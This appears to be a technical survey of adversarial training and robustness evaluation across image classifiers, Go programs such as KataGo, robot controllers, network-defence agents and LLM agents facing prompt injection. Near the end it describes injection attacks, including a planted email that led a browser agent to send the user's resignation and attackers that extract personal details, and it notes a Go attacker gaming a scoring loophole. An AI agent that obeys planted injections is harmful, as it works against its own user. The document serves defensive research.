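AutoAttack is the standard test for image defences. It combines three gradient-based attacks with one query-based attack. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, APGD-T pushes the image towards particular wrong labels, and FAB-T searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The query-based attack, Square, changes random square patches of the image using only the network's output as a guide.

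Zou and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds altered images against one network and shows them to another. The table gives accuracy in percent for the six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The transfer column gives each version's lowest accuracy on images built against any of the other three.

| Version | PGD, $\ell_2$ 7.0 | Transfer, $\ell_2$ 7.0 | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | APGD-CE | APGD-T | Square |
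|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL | 5.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| SL-adv | 5.0 | 9.5 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| RL | 55.8 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| RL-adv | 48.6 | 22.6 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 32.4 |

Without adversarial training, the 51-point advantage of reinforcement learning appears only in the first column. Adversarial images made to fool a supervised network also fooled the RL network more than 90% of the time. Inputs that fool the RL network evidently exist well within the perturbation budget, but PGD couldn't find them by following that network's own gradients.

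The RL network's advantage disappears under AutoAttack, which Zou and colleagues attribute to its adaptive search, but it also disappears under ordinary PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit (third column). They attribute the PGD result to the sign step in $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which discards the size of the gradient. But by their own formula, the $\ell_2$ attack also discards the overall size, because it divides each gradient by its length. The reason must be something else, perhaps the fixed step of 0.3. During the attack, successive gradients on the RL network pointed in slightly opposite directions (an average cosine of about −0.2, against 0.8 for SL), as happens when a search keeps stepping over a peak and back, so smaller steps might have worked much better.

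The paper gives the budget for the AutoAttack columns as "7.0" without naming a norm. It can't be the same $\ell_2$ budget as in the PGD test, because AutoAttack, the stronger attack, would then have done worse than PGD against both supervised networks. The scores are close to those for PGD at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, so 7.0 probably means an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 7/255.

The Square column probably shows accuracy after all four attacks, not after Square alone. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the network still classifies correctly. That would explain why FAB-T has exactly the same scores as APGD-T for every network and dataset in the paper. If so, the near-tie between SL and RL in the Square column is weak evidence about query-based attacks in particular.

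### How gradient masking works

A gradient attack assumes that the slope at the current image points towards a more damaging one. Suppose that an attacker may change an image by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and that the network mislabels it once the loss passes 0.9. On a smooth network with loss $L=\delta$, the slope is always 1, and the attacker climbs all the way to $\delta=1$ and succeeds. A second network has the same overall trend with ripples added:

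$$L(\delta)=\delta+0.3\sin(20\,\delta).$$

The attacker takes small steps from zero and reaches the top of the first ripple at $\delta\approx0.09$, where the loss is only 0.38. The loss falls just beyond that point, so the search stops and the network looks robust. But at $\delta=1$ the loss is 1.27. An attacker who runs the search on the smooth network and applies the resulting $\delta$ to this one succeeds immediately.

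This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. Gradients can be missing or wrong, for instance because of rounding or a step with no derivative. They can be random if the defence makes random choices at test time. Or they can vanish or explode when the defence chains many computations together. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a recent example of the first kind, in which classifiers trained to read voting ballots became so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. A modified loss function overcame this.

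The RL network makes random choices only during training, so the finished classifier isn't random. It seems to have learned misleading gradients like those of the rippled network. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, and Zou and colleagues report results for three of them.

| Sign of masking | Results for the RL network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Attacks without access to the network's internals beat attacks with it | Yes: transferred images left 8% accuracy, direct attacks about half |
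| Allowing larger changes barely helps the attacker | Yes: accuracy was 71.2% at $\ell_2$ 0.5 and 69.1% at 2.0 |
| Unlimited changes do not give 100% success | Suggestive: 55.8% accuracy remained at 7.0, which is large but not unlimited |
| One-step attacks beat repeated ones | Not reported |
| Random sampling finds fooling images that gradient attacks miss | Not reported |

Adversarial training reduced the masking without removing it. In the transfer experiment, RL-adv kept 46.9% accuracy under direct attacks but only 22.6% on images built against SL-adv, a gap of 24 points. The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.15 for such gaps. Zou and colleagues cite RL-adv's 48.6% accuracy under PGD, against 5.0% for SL-adv, as evidence for combining the two methods. With transferred images included, the comparison is at most 22.6% against 5.0%, which is still a large advantage but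 less than half the one they cite.

They argue that disrupting gradients has practical value because PGD remains a default attack and attackers would have to develop a more sophisticated one. The transfer result undercuts this argument, because anyone who can train an ordinary supervised network on the same data can get past the RL defence. In these experiments, that took 20 minutes.

### Earlier defences with the same problem

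Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the remaining two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Two years later, most researchers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using only well-known techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately masked gradients by making the network's output jump in response to tiny changes in the image. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 18.5%.

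Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence prevents the training attack from finding images that fool the network, the network is never trained on those images. RL-adv also combines another defence with adversarial training, so its advantage over SL-adv under AutoAttack is somewhat surprising and deserves a test designed for it.

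Such tests used to need an expert for every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody could automate them. But *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported that the best AI agent succeeded against 21% of real published defences. Agents have become far more capable since then, so a custom attack on a network like RL-adv should now take much less work to build.

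Some image defences adapt while in use, rather than staying fixed after training. They clean each image before classifying it, or adjust the network's weights or activations for each image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found little benefit. Every original paper had overstated its defence's robustness, and four of the defences made the underlying network weaker. One of those four had a reported accuracy of 57.8% under attack, but a better attack reduced this to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the same network kept without the defence.

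The largest real gain was from zero to 33.7%, whereas the original paper had reported 69.7%. That defence took 176 times as long to classify an image, and ordinary adversarial training gives better results without slowing classification. Croce and colleagues explain that a defence that runs its own search on every image is hard to attack by gradient, so standard tests like AutoAttack can fail on it. A later paper, *TARO* (2026), proposes cleaning images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, and reports better accuracy under adaptive $\ell_\infty$ attacks than earlier methods of this type.

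### Does reinforcement learning improve adversarial training?

The gain from reinforcement learning alone is mostly masking, so the more important claim is about RL-adv. On CIFAR-10, RL-adv had 36.27% accuracy under APGD-CE and SL-adv had 24.87%, a difference of 11.4 points. Under both APGD-T and FAB-T, RL-adv had 35.4% and SL-adv had 21.77%, a difference of 13.6 points. In the final column of the results table, RL-adv is ahead by 12.9 points.

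These gaps are too large to dismiss as simple masking, because AutoAttack removed the whole advantage that RL had without adversarial training. But they hardly appear on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, SL-adv was slightly ahead of RL-adv under APGD-CE (19.0% against 18.0%) and slightly behind in the final column (14.0% against 15.1%). On ImageNet-100, RL-adv was 0.9 points ahead under attack but 12 points behind on unaltered images (45.9% against 58.0%). Zou and colleagues suggest that each dataset may need its own training settings.

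Differences in training could explain the CIFAR-10 result without any special property of reinforcement learning. If RL-adv also made 2,000 passes, it trained on 20 times as many altered images as the supervised network. The supervised network might have improved with the same amount of training, though long training can make networks overfit.

The other difference is the balance inside TRADES, which adds an accuracy loss to a consistency loss multiplied by $\beta$. The reward scales the accuracy loss by the chance of a right guess, which is at most 0.55. If the consistency loss kept its full weight, setting $\beta$ to 6 in RL-adv would have the effect of at least

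$$\frac{6}{0.55}\approx 11$$

in SL-adv, and a higher $\beta$ is the usual way to buy robustness with clean accuracy. The paper writes both losses with the same symbol, so it is unclear whether this happened. Training SL-adv for longer, and with several values of $\beta$, would settle both questions.

TRADES can also cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES training runs produced jagged losses and overstated accuracy under PGD. This is another reason to rely on the AutoAttack scores for both adversarially trained networks.

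### A weak baseline

Even the better of the two falls far short of current image defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. The table compares them with Zou and colleagues' networks after the full AutoAttack, although the attack on those networks probably had a slightly smaller budget.

| Defence | Unaltered images, % | Under AutoAttack, % |
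|---|---|---|
| SL-adv, six layers | 87.0 | 19.6 |
| RL-adv, six layers | 86.3 | 32.4 |
| "Fast is better than free", ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| Average of the 98 defences | 87.5 | 53.4 |
| Best of the 98 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

The average defence is about as accurate as RL-adv on unaltered images and 21 points more accurate under attack. Much of that advantage comes from bigger networks and more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack by working out how to divide computing power between network size and data. They predict that with further scaling, this accuracy would level off near 90%.

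Modest-sized networks also do much better than SL-adv, so size doesn't fully explain the gap. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an 18-layer network trained with ten-step attacks kept 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Single-step training can also work well. *SORA* (2026) lists two single-step methods at about 49% under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, while SL-adv kept 25.1% under a longer PGD attack of the same size. Both methods were trained for the 8/255 budget, whereas SL-adv was trained on changes of up to 3/255. They also lost more clean accuracy than SL-adv, ending at about 79 to 80%.

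So RL-adv beat a baseline trained against a much weaker attack. It might also improve a strong baseline, but an 11-point gain over a network at 25% is little indication of what it would add to one at 50%. It would be useful to repeat the comparison on a ResNet-18, training both versions with multi-step attacks at 8/255. Other recent work already tests new ideas in this way. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds its component to three established forms of adversarial training and evaluates each with AutoAttack.

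### The learning rule without a learning attacker

Zou and colleagues changed how the classifier learns and kept the attack procedure fixed. As in standard adversarial training for images, the attack generates new altered images throughout training but does not learn. The co-training experiments on language models mostly compared models that were all trained with reinforcement learning, only some of which faced a learning attacker. The image results therefore can't show whether a learning attacker helps, but they suggest checking the language-model results for gradient masking. GCG also follows gradients, so masking could partly explain a low GCG success rate against a model trained with reinforcement learning.

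Zou and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for fooling images but does not remove them, and that it is not a sufficient defence by itself. They also list the resources training requires, the restriction to convolutional networks, and the lack of attacks designed specifically against reinforcement-learned classifiers. They do not discuss the strength of the supervised baseline.

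Image researchers have also trained the attack. *LAS-AT* (2022) uses a second network to choose the settings of the PGD attack for each training image. This network trains alongside the classifier, so its choices for the same image change as the classifier becomes more robust. This is much closer to co-training, although the second network only tunes a standard attack. No image study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attacks chosen by reinforcement learning with a fixed procedure under matched conditions. The best defences on RobustBench still come from adversarial training with larger networks and more data.

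## Game-playing, control and network-defence agents

Most of the language-model papers never tested the finished defender against a new attacker trained to beat it. Researchers who study game-playing agents or agents that control simulated robots often run this test, and some have repeated it after each round of defence. Their results are the most direct evidence of how well adversarial training protects against attackers that can practise on the defender.

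### Scores without a judge

In Go, the rules determine the winner, so an attacker can't succeed by exploiting a judge's mistakes. The defender also can't protect itself by refusing to play. Researchers can therefore estimate exploitability directly by training a new attacker until it wins or stops improving.

It can be hard to tell when an attacker has stopped improving. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 processor) and then abruptly found a winning strategy.

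Exact rewards can also have loopholes. One of the researchers' attackers learned to prolong games to the move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. Counting those games as losses reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with 64 or more visits per move.

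*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attacker that beats the Go program KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used ten million. The attacker loses to amateurs, and one of the paper's authors learned to carry out the attack by hand.

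Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers tried nine rounds of training against new attackers, and separately built a Go program around a different type of network. Their attackers could query the defended network but had no access to its weights.

The table gives attackers' win rates in percent. The attackers' training totals include the training of the earlier attackers they started from, and the brackets show each total as a share of all the training of the network under attack.

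| Network under attack | Old attacker | New attacker, 4,096 visits | New attacker, 65,536 visits | New attacker's GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97 | – | 2,223 (10%) |
| Fixed positions, December 2023 | 0 | 65 | 27 | 4,476 (13%) |
| Fixed positions, May 2024 | 3 | 75 | 56 | 3,671 (9%) |
| Nine rounds, next attacker in the series | about 3 | 59 | 42 | 7,337 (26%) |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | about 3 | 4 | – | 1,401 (5%) |
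| Transformer network | 2.5 | – | 78 | 2,632 (467%) |

### Training on fixed positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. A year later, the original attacker no longer won any games. But after further training, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Another new attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

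In February 2024 the main developer added positions from both attacks to the training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which reached a 75% win rate after 293 more GPU-days.

The percentages in the table understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence. They divide the attacker's compute by the compute used to create a superhuman Go player, most of which had nothing to do with defence. KataGo's training took roughly 18,400 GPU-days between the start of the adversarial training and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went on the special positions, the defence used about 55 GPU-days, less than a fifth of the last attacker's extra training. Fixing a known attack took little compute, but the fix did not work against small variations of that attack.

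### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence is closer to the co-training of language models, though its rounds are much longer. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Then the attacker trained against the frozen defender.

After nine rounds, the defender beat all the attackers it had faced, usually more than 95% of the time with enough search. The next attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Every attacker used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A person who knew how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but the network's training against one version did not transfer well to the next.

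Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker separately, without letting it practise against the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker, from a different starting point, won 91% and 5%. The nine rounds had therefore helped, since the original attacker beat the undefended network 97% of the time at 4,096 visits. But testing with only these two attackers would have made the defence seem nearly unbeatable when given plenty of search.

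In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the new attackers did poorly whenever the defender used 16 or more visits, so those defenders looked strong. The final attacker later beat all of them, even when they used much more search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck on a mediocre strategy. A similar failure would be easy to miss in a tournament between saved attackers and defenders, like MAGIC's.

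The defenders' nine training periods took 282 GPU-days in total and the attackers' took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The final defender also seems to have lost some general skill, since the original network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

### Is the network design to blame?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, which might fail on large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

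The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer without retraining. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strategies it wouldn't use. The transformer was also trained for far less time than KataGo, which is another possible explanation.

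A later result on network design is more encouraging. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They tested this mixed network and a purely convolutional one against the original cyclic attacker, playing 24 openings that already contained a ring 30 times each. The attacker won 70.4% of games against the purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

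Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so self-play can't explain the first figure. But the test used an old attacker, which had won 0% of games against KataGo's patched network too. The result shows that the mixed network handles these rings better, but someone would have to train a new attacker against it to find out whether it is hard to attack.

KataGo's loss to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in July 2026 provides little evidence about this weakness. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap and took the deciding game with calm, territorial play.

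### New attackers in other games

Self-play often makes agents harder to exploit without making them safe. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes training new attackers against saved versions of Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. It reports that in a small three-player form of the game, these attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Attackers trained with a stronger learning method might have earned more.

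*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took the highest-rated agent from each of several two-player training methods and trained a new opponent against it. Nearly all of these agents were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. But the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against every agent, so none was close to a Nash equilibrium.

Reward is a less useful measure of robustness when the players' interests overlap. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested fixed agents in a coin-collecting game where both players can do well. An attacker rewarded only for hurting its partner drove every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins. This ruined the game for both players without exposing any weakness in the agents.

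The paper therefore also used attackers that had to keep playing sensibly. These found real mistakes, such as an agent's assumption that players always move around each other clockwise. Agents trained against such attackers scored well against them in testing. AdvGame applies a similar rule to language models by giving the attacker no reward for making the defender write gibberish.

### Control agents with corrupted sensors

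A robot's controller uses sensor readings to set the robot's movements. In the usual threat model, the attacker changes the readings slightly while the robot's real position stays the same. Zhang and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At each step the real state is $s$, and the attacker shows the controller a false state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The controller acts on $\hat s$, but the action's consequences depend on $s$.

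Their defence adds a smoothness penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, of the general form

$$\lambda\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr),$$

where $D$ measures how far the controller's choice of action shifts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Like the consistency loss in TRADES, it searches for bad inputs to the current model but has no attacker that learns.

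The penalty treats all shifts in action the same, although some barely matter and others make the robot fall over several steps later. A learned attacker can tell them apart because its reward depends on the whole episode. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also report a theoretical finding by Zhang and colleagues that, under the best possible attack, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

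ATLA, from 2021, alternates between training the controller and training an attacker. Its attack, SA-RL, uses reinforcement learning with the false sensor readings as the attacker's actions, which becomes difficult when there are many readings. PA-AD, a later attack, first selects a change in the controller's action and then calculates readings that cause it. PA-ATLA uses PA-AD in alternating training.

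*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared these defences with WocaR and the paper's own method, PROTECTED, on four simulated walking or running robots. WocaR estimates the worst reward an attacker could cause and trains the controller to raise it, without training a separate attacker. The table gives average reward per episode, where higher is better for the defender.

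| Robot | Attack | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 3,291 | 3,449 | 3,616 | 3,652 |
| | SA-RL | 1,772 | 1,529 | 2,390 | 2,526 |
| | PA-AD | 1,232 | 2,521 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | None | 3,842 | 4,178 | 4,156 | 6,319 |
| | SA-RL | 3,663 | 3,450 | 3,770 | 6,085 |
| | PA-AD | 1,224 | 2,248 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 6,157 | 6,289 | 6,032 | 7,095 |
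| | SA-RL | 5,058 | 4,872 | 5,365 | 5,089 |
| | PA-AD | 2,576 | 3,840 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | None | 5,359 | 5,469 | 5,596 | 5,769 |
| | SA-RL | 3,765 | 3,694 | 3,822 | 4,524 |
| | PA-AD | 220 | 2,986 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

ATLA looked fairly robust on Ant under the older SA-RL attack, with a reward of 3,765, but its reward fell to 220 under PA-AD. The drop between attacks was smallest on Hopper, which has 11 sensor readings, and largest on Ant, which has 111. This fits the idea that SA-RL was less effective with many readings and so made ATLA look more robust than it was. ATLA had also trained against SA-RL, the weaker of the two attacks.

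Comparing the two alternating methods amounts to an opponent-swap test, because ATLA trained against SA-RL, PA-ATLA trained against PA-AD, and both then faced both attacks. On all four robots, each method did better than the other under the attack it had trained against. On Hopper, training with PA-AD, the newer attack, raised the score under PA-AD by 1,289. But SA-RL hurts PA-ATLA more than PA-AD does, so if an attacker can choose between the two, the worst score rises by only 297, from 1,232 to 1,529.

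WocaR has no learned attacker, but it did slightly better than both alternating methods under both attacks on all four robots. In this benchmark, a good direct estimate of the worst case worked at least as well as training against an opponent. The main comparison doesn't include the smoothness penalty alone, so we can't tell from it how much either approach adds to that simpler defence.

### Choosing a policy during deployment

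ATLA and WocaR each train one policy for the worst attack and use it whatever happens. Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that this lowers performance when attacks are weak or absent. PROTECTED instead trains several policies, five in the main experiments, and learns during deployment which to use.

In training, each new policy $\pi$ is chosen together with an attacker $\nu$ to make this gap as large as possible:

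$$J(\pi,\nu)-\max_k J(\pi_k,\nu).$$

Here $J$ is the defender's average reward, and $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ are the policies already in the set. The attacker looks for an attack that the new policy handles much better than any of the old ones, rather than one that minimises the reward. This is meant to make each added policy cover a different situation.

During deployment, the defender picks one policy at random for each episode. It starts with equal chances and then makes each policy's chance proportional to

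$$\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_t \hat R_t\Bigr).$$

The estimate $\hat R_t$ is zero if the defender didn't use that policy in episode $t$. Otherwise it is the reward divided by the probability of picking that policy, which keeps rarely used policies from being undervalued. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the probabilities change, and the networks stay fixed.

With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and at most one unit of reward in each of $H$ steps, the expected average loss compared with always using the best policy in the set is at most

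$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes this is about $0.2H$, a fifth of the highest possible reward, so the guarantee is weak at that scale. The defender did better in the experiments, finding the best policy within 800 episodes against attackers that didn't change. It also had a higher average reward than WocaR and PA-ATLA when PA-AD attacks on Ant switched on and off during deployment.

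Under PA-AD, PROTECTED had the highest reward on every robot. Its lead was large on Walker2d and Ant, but on HalfCheetah its reward was only 142 higher than WocaR's, and under SA-RL it was 276 lower. Results were also mixed under weaker attacks. With random noise, PROTECTED led WocaR by 2,065 on Walker2d but by only 20 on Hopper.

Some of this may reflect better basic controllers. On Walker2d, PROTECTED was already more than 2,000 ahead with no attack. Liu, Deng and colleagues would expect that if the other methods sacrifice ordinary performance, but better training could also explain it. The reported spreads come from 50 episodes and don't show how much the results would vary if each method were retrained.

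The method took about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR. Three policies were nearly as good as seven on these robots, though that may not hold elsewhere. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that some problems with only two states and two actions need at least $2^H$ policies to come close to the best possible defence, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, that is 1,024 policies.

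### Defending simulated networks

A network-defence agent protects a group of computers from an intruder. The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, contests that began in 2021, in which entrants submit a defender for a simulated network. The network in the second challenge has 13 machines in three zones. The defender can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. It loses points while the intruder controls machines, and many more if the intruder disrupts the most important server. It also loses points for restoring a machine, because this interrupts legitimate work, so it can't win by constantly restoring everything.

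The intruders in that challenge are two scripts. One has the network layout and goes straight to the important server, while the other explores the network as it goes. Reinforcement learning against them is equivalent to training on a fixed list of attacks. A defender could score well by recognising which script it faces and using the response prepared for it, without being any better against an intruder that behaves differently.

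An opponent-swap test would show this. Researchers would train one defender against the scripts and another against an attacker that learns, then test both defenders against the scripts, the learning attacker and new attackers trained against each defender. The results on Walker2d and the other robots suggest that each defender would do best against the kind of opponent it trained with.

Choosing between the two defenders would then depend on who attacks. Suppose the script-trained defender scores −10 against scripts and −60 against new attackers, and the other scores −20 and −35. If a share $p$ of intruders behave like the scripts, the script-trained defender is better when

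$$-10p-60(1-p) > -20p-35(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 71%. A developer who expects mostly automated attacks might reasonably choose it. But intruders can change their behaviour once they learn what the defender is weak against, so $p$ may not stay above 71% for long.

### Which findings carry over to language models?

In Go, fixing known attacks was easy and effective, but it left close variants that a new attacker could find. The same is probably true of language models. KataGo had advantages that no language model has, including a clear definition of failure, superhuman skill and a small set of legal moves (at most 361 points and a pass). If adversarial training left gaps in KataGo, it would be surprising if it left none in a system that accepts any text.

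Narrow attackers are a problem in both settings. All nine rounds in Go produced cyclic attacks, and Wallace and colleagues found that their language-model attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Training an attacker against several defenders at once made its attacks more diverse. The robustness of Wallace and colleagues' defenders to held-out prompt injections also rose fairly steadily during self-play, so training against a narrow attacker can still improve robustness to attacks not seen in training.

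In both fields, the ranking of defences also depends on the attacker. ATLA and PA-ATLA swapped ranks when the attack changed. Similarly, in tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame had a large lead over Self-RedTeam under PAIR but not under GCG. Evaluations should therefore test each defence against several new attackers and score it by its worst result.

The amount of training attackers need in Go is harder to apply to language models. Go attackers needed 18 times as much training as the defenders, while MAGIC gives each side the same number of steps. Language-model attackers may therefore be undertrained, but they may also need less training because they can already write fluent, persuasive text, whereas a Go attacker has to discover a strategy that ordinary play almost never produces. Starting from a strong player didn't help in Go. When Tseng and colleagues tried to turn KataGo's own network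 into an attacker, it made no progress in 50 million training steps.

The methods that rely most on exact rewards are the least likely to carry over to language models. KataGo can use extra search to catch some of its mistakes because the rules determine how each game ends. PROTECTED can change policies because it receives its reward after every episode. A deployed language model gets no such signal when it gives a harmful answer. A judge would have to supply one, and an attacker could then try to fool the judge as well as the model.

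## Prompt injection, filters and deployed products

Reinforcement learning against prompt injection can use rewards almost as clear as those in a game, because a program can often check whether an agent has sent an email or revealed a password. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is something a program can't reliably check. OpenAI has trained commercial products against learned prompt-injection attackers.

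### When the user is the victim

An indirect prompt injection is planted in something an agent reads and makes the agent work against its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

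Refusal is a poor defence against prompt injection, because an agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious lets anyone who writes a web page stop it. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can't ignore the page either, because the page also holds the information and buttons it needs. Researchers therefore measure task completion alongside the attack success rate (ASR). The two can rise together, since an agent can finish the user's purchase and still leak a security code.

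A low ASR can also mean that the agent isn't capable of much, since an agent that can't carry out the user's instructions often can't carry out the attacker's either. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC's 7B chat defender as a tool-using agent. Adaptive injections succeeded 18.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% for an untouched Qwen3.5-9B. But when nobody attacked, MAGIC's model finished only 25.5% of tasks, while the Qwen model finished 77.9%.

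### A learning injector against a frozen one

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind AgentSafeEvo) describes ARLAS, a system that trains an attacker and an agent together. The agent does short tasks on simulated web pages from the BrowserGym benchmark, and its instructions include invented personal details. At each step, the attacker adds text to a random line of the page. If any of the personal details appear in the agent's next action, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent finishes the task, it gets 1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent fails or runs out of steps, both get −1, so the agent can't win by doing nothing.

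The agent and the attacker both start by imitating successful runs by larger models. During reinforcement learning, the agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all earlier checkpoints, so that it can still resist old attacks. The attacker trains only against the latest agent.

The closest static baseline is ART, which trains the agent against a frozen attacker. A second frozen model criticises failed injections and suggests revisions, an approach partly from Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B as percentages. The first four columns come from unseen BrowserGym tasks, and AgentDojo is a separate benchmark.

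| Agent | ASR, ARLAS's attacker | ASR, average of four attackers | Tasks finished, ARLAS's attacker | Tasks finished, no attack | AgentDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55 | 19 | 15 | 38 | 6.3 |
| Trained on tasks only | 48 | 19 | 26 | 59 | 8.0 |
| Frozen attacker (ART) | 39 | 15 | 34 | 57 | 6.5 |
| Learning attacker, latest only | 41 | 15 | 33 | 55 | 6.6 |
| ARLAS | 34 | 12 | 35 | 56 | 5.4 |

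ARLAS lowered the attack success rate by 21 points against its own attacker. Training with a frozen attacker lowered it by 16 points, even though that training did not include the attacker used in this test. Training with a learning attacker but without its older checkpoints did no better than training with a frozen one, so the variety of past attackers seems to matter at least as much as the learning. The five-point gap between ARLAS and frozen-attacker training is also close to the measurement noise, since Wang and colleagues report a rate of 37% elsewhere for what appears to be the same pairing of final agent and final attacker.

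Their results for Qwen3 14B are worse. The final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the original model and 17% against the fully trained one. They point out that this model was already fairly safe, which left little to improve, but the training evidently didn't protect it from its strongest attacker.

### Fixed templates, co-training and demonstrations

CoER has a better control, a Qwen3.5-9B defender that Zhang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on fixed injection templates, with the same defender settings as in their co-trained version. Their adaptive attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise later ones after seeing how the agent reacted. Programs check whether the attack worked and whether the agent finished the task. "Safe completion" is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the attack failed. All figures are percentages.

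| Agent | ASR, fixed templates | ASR, adaptive | Safe completion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 13.1 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Fixed templates, GRPO | 6.2 | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| Fixed templates, PPO | 5.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-trained, latest opponents only | 4.6 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
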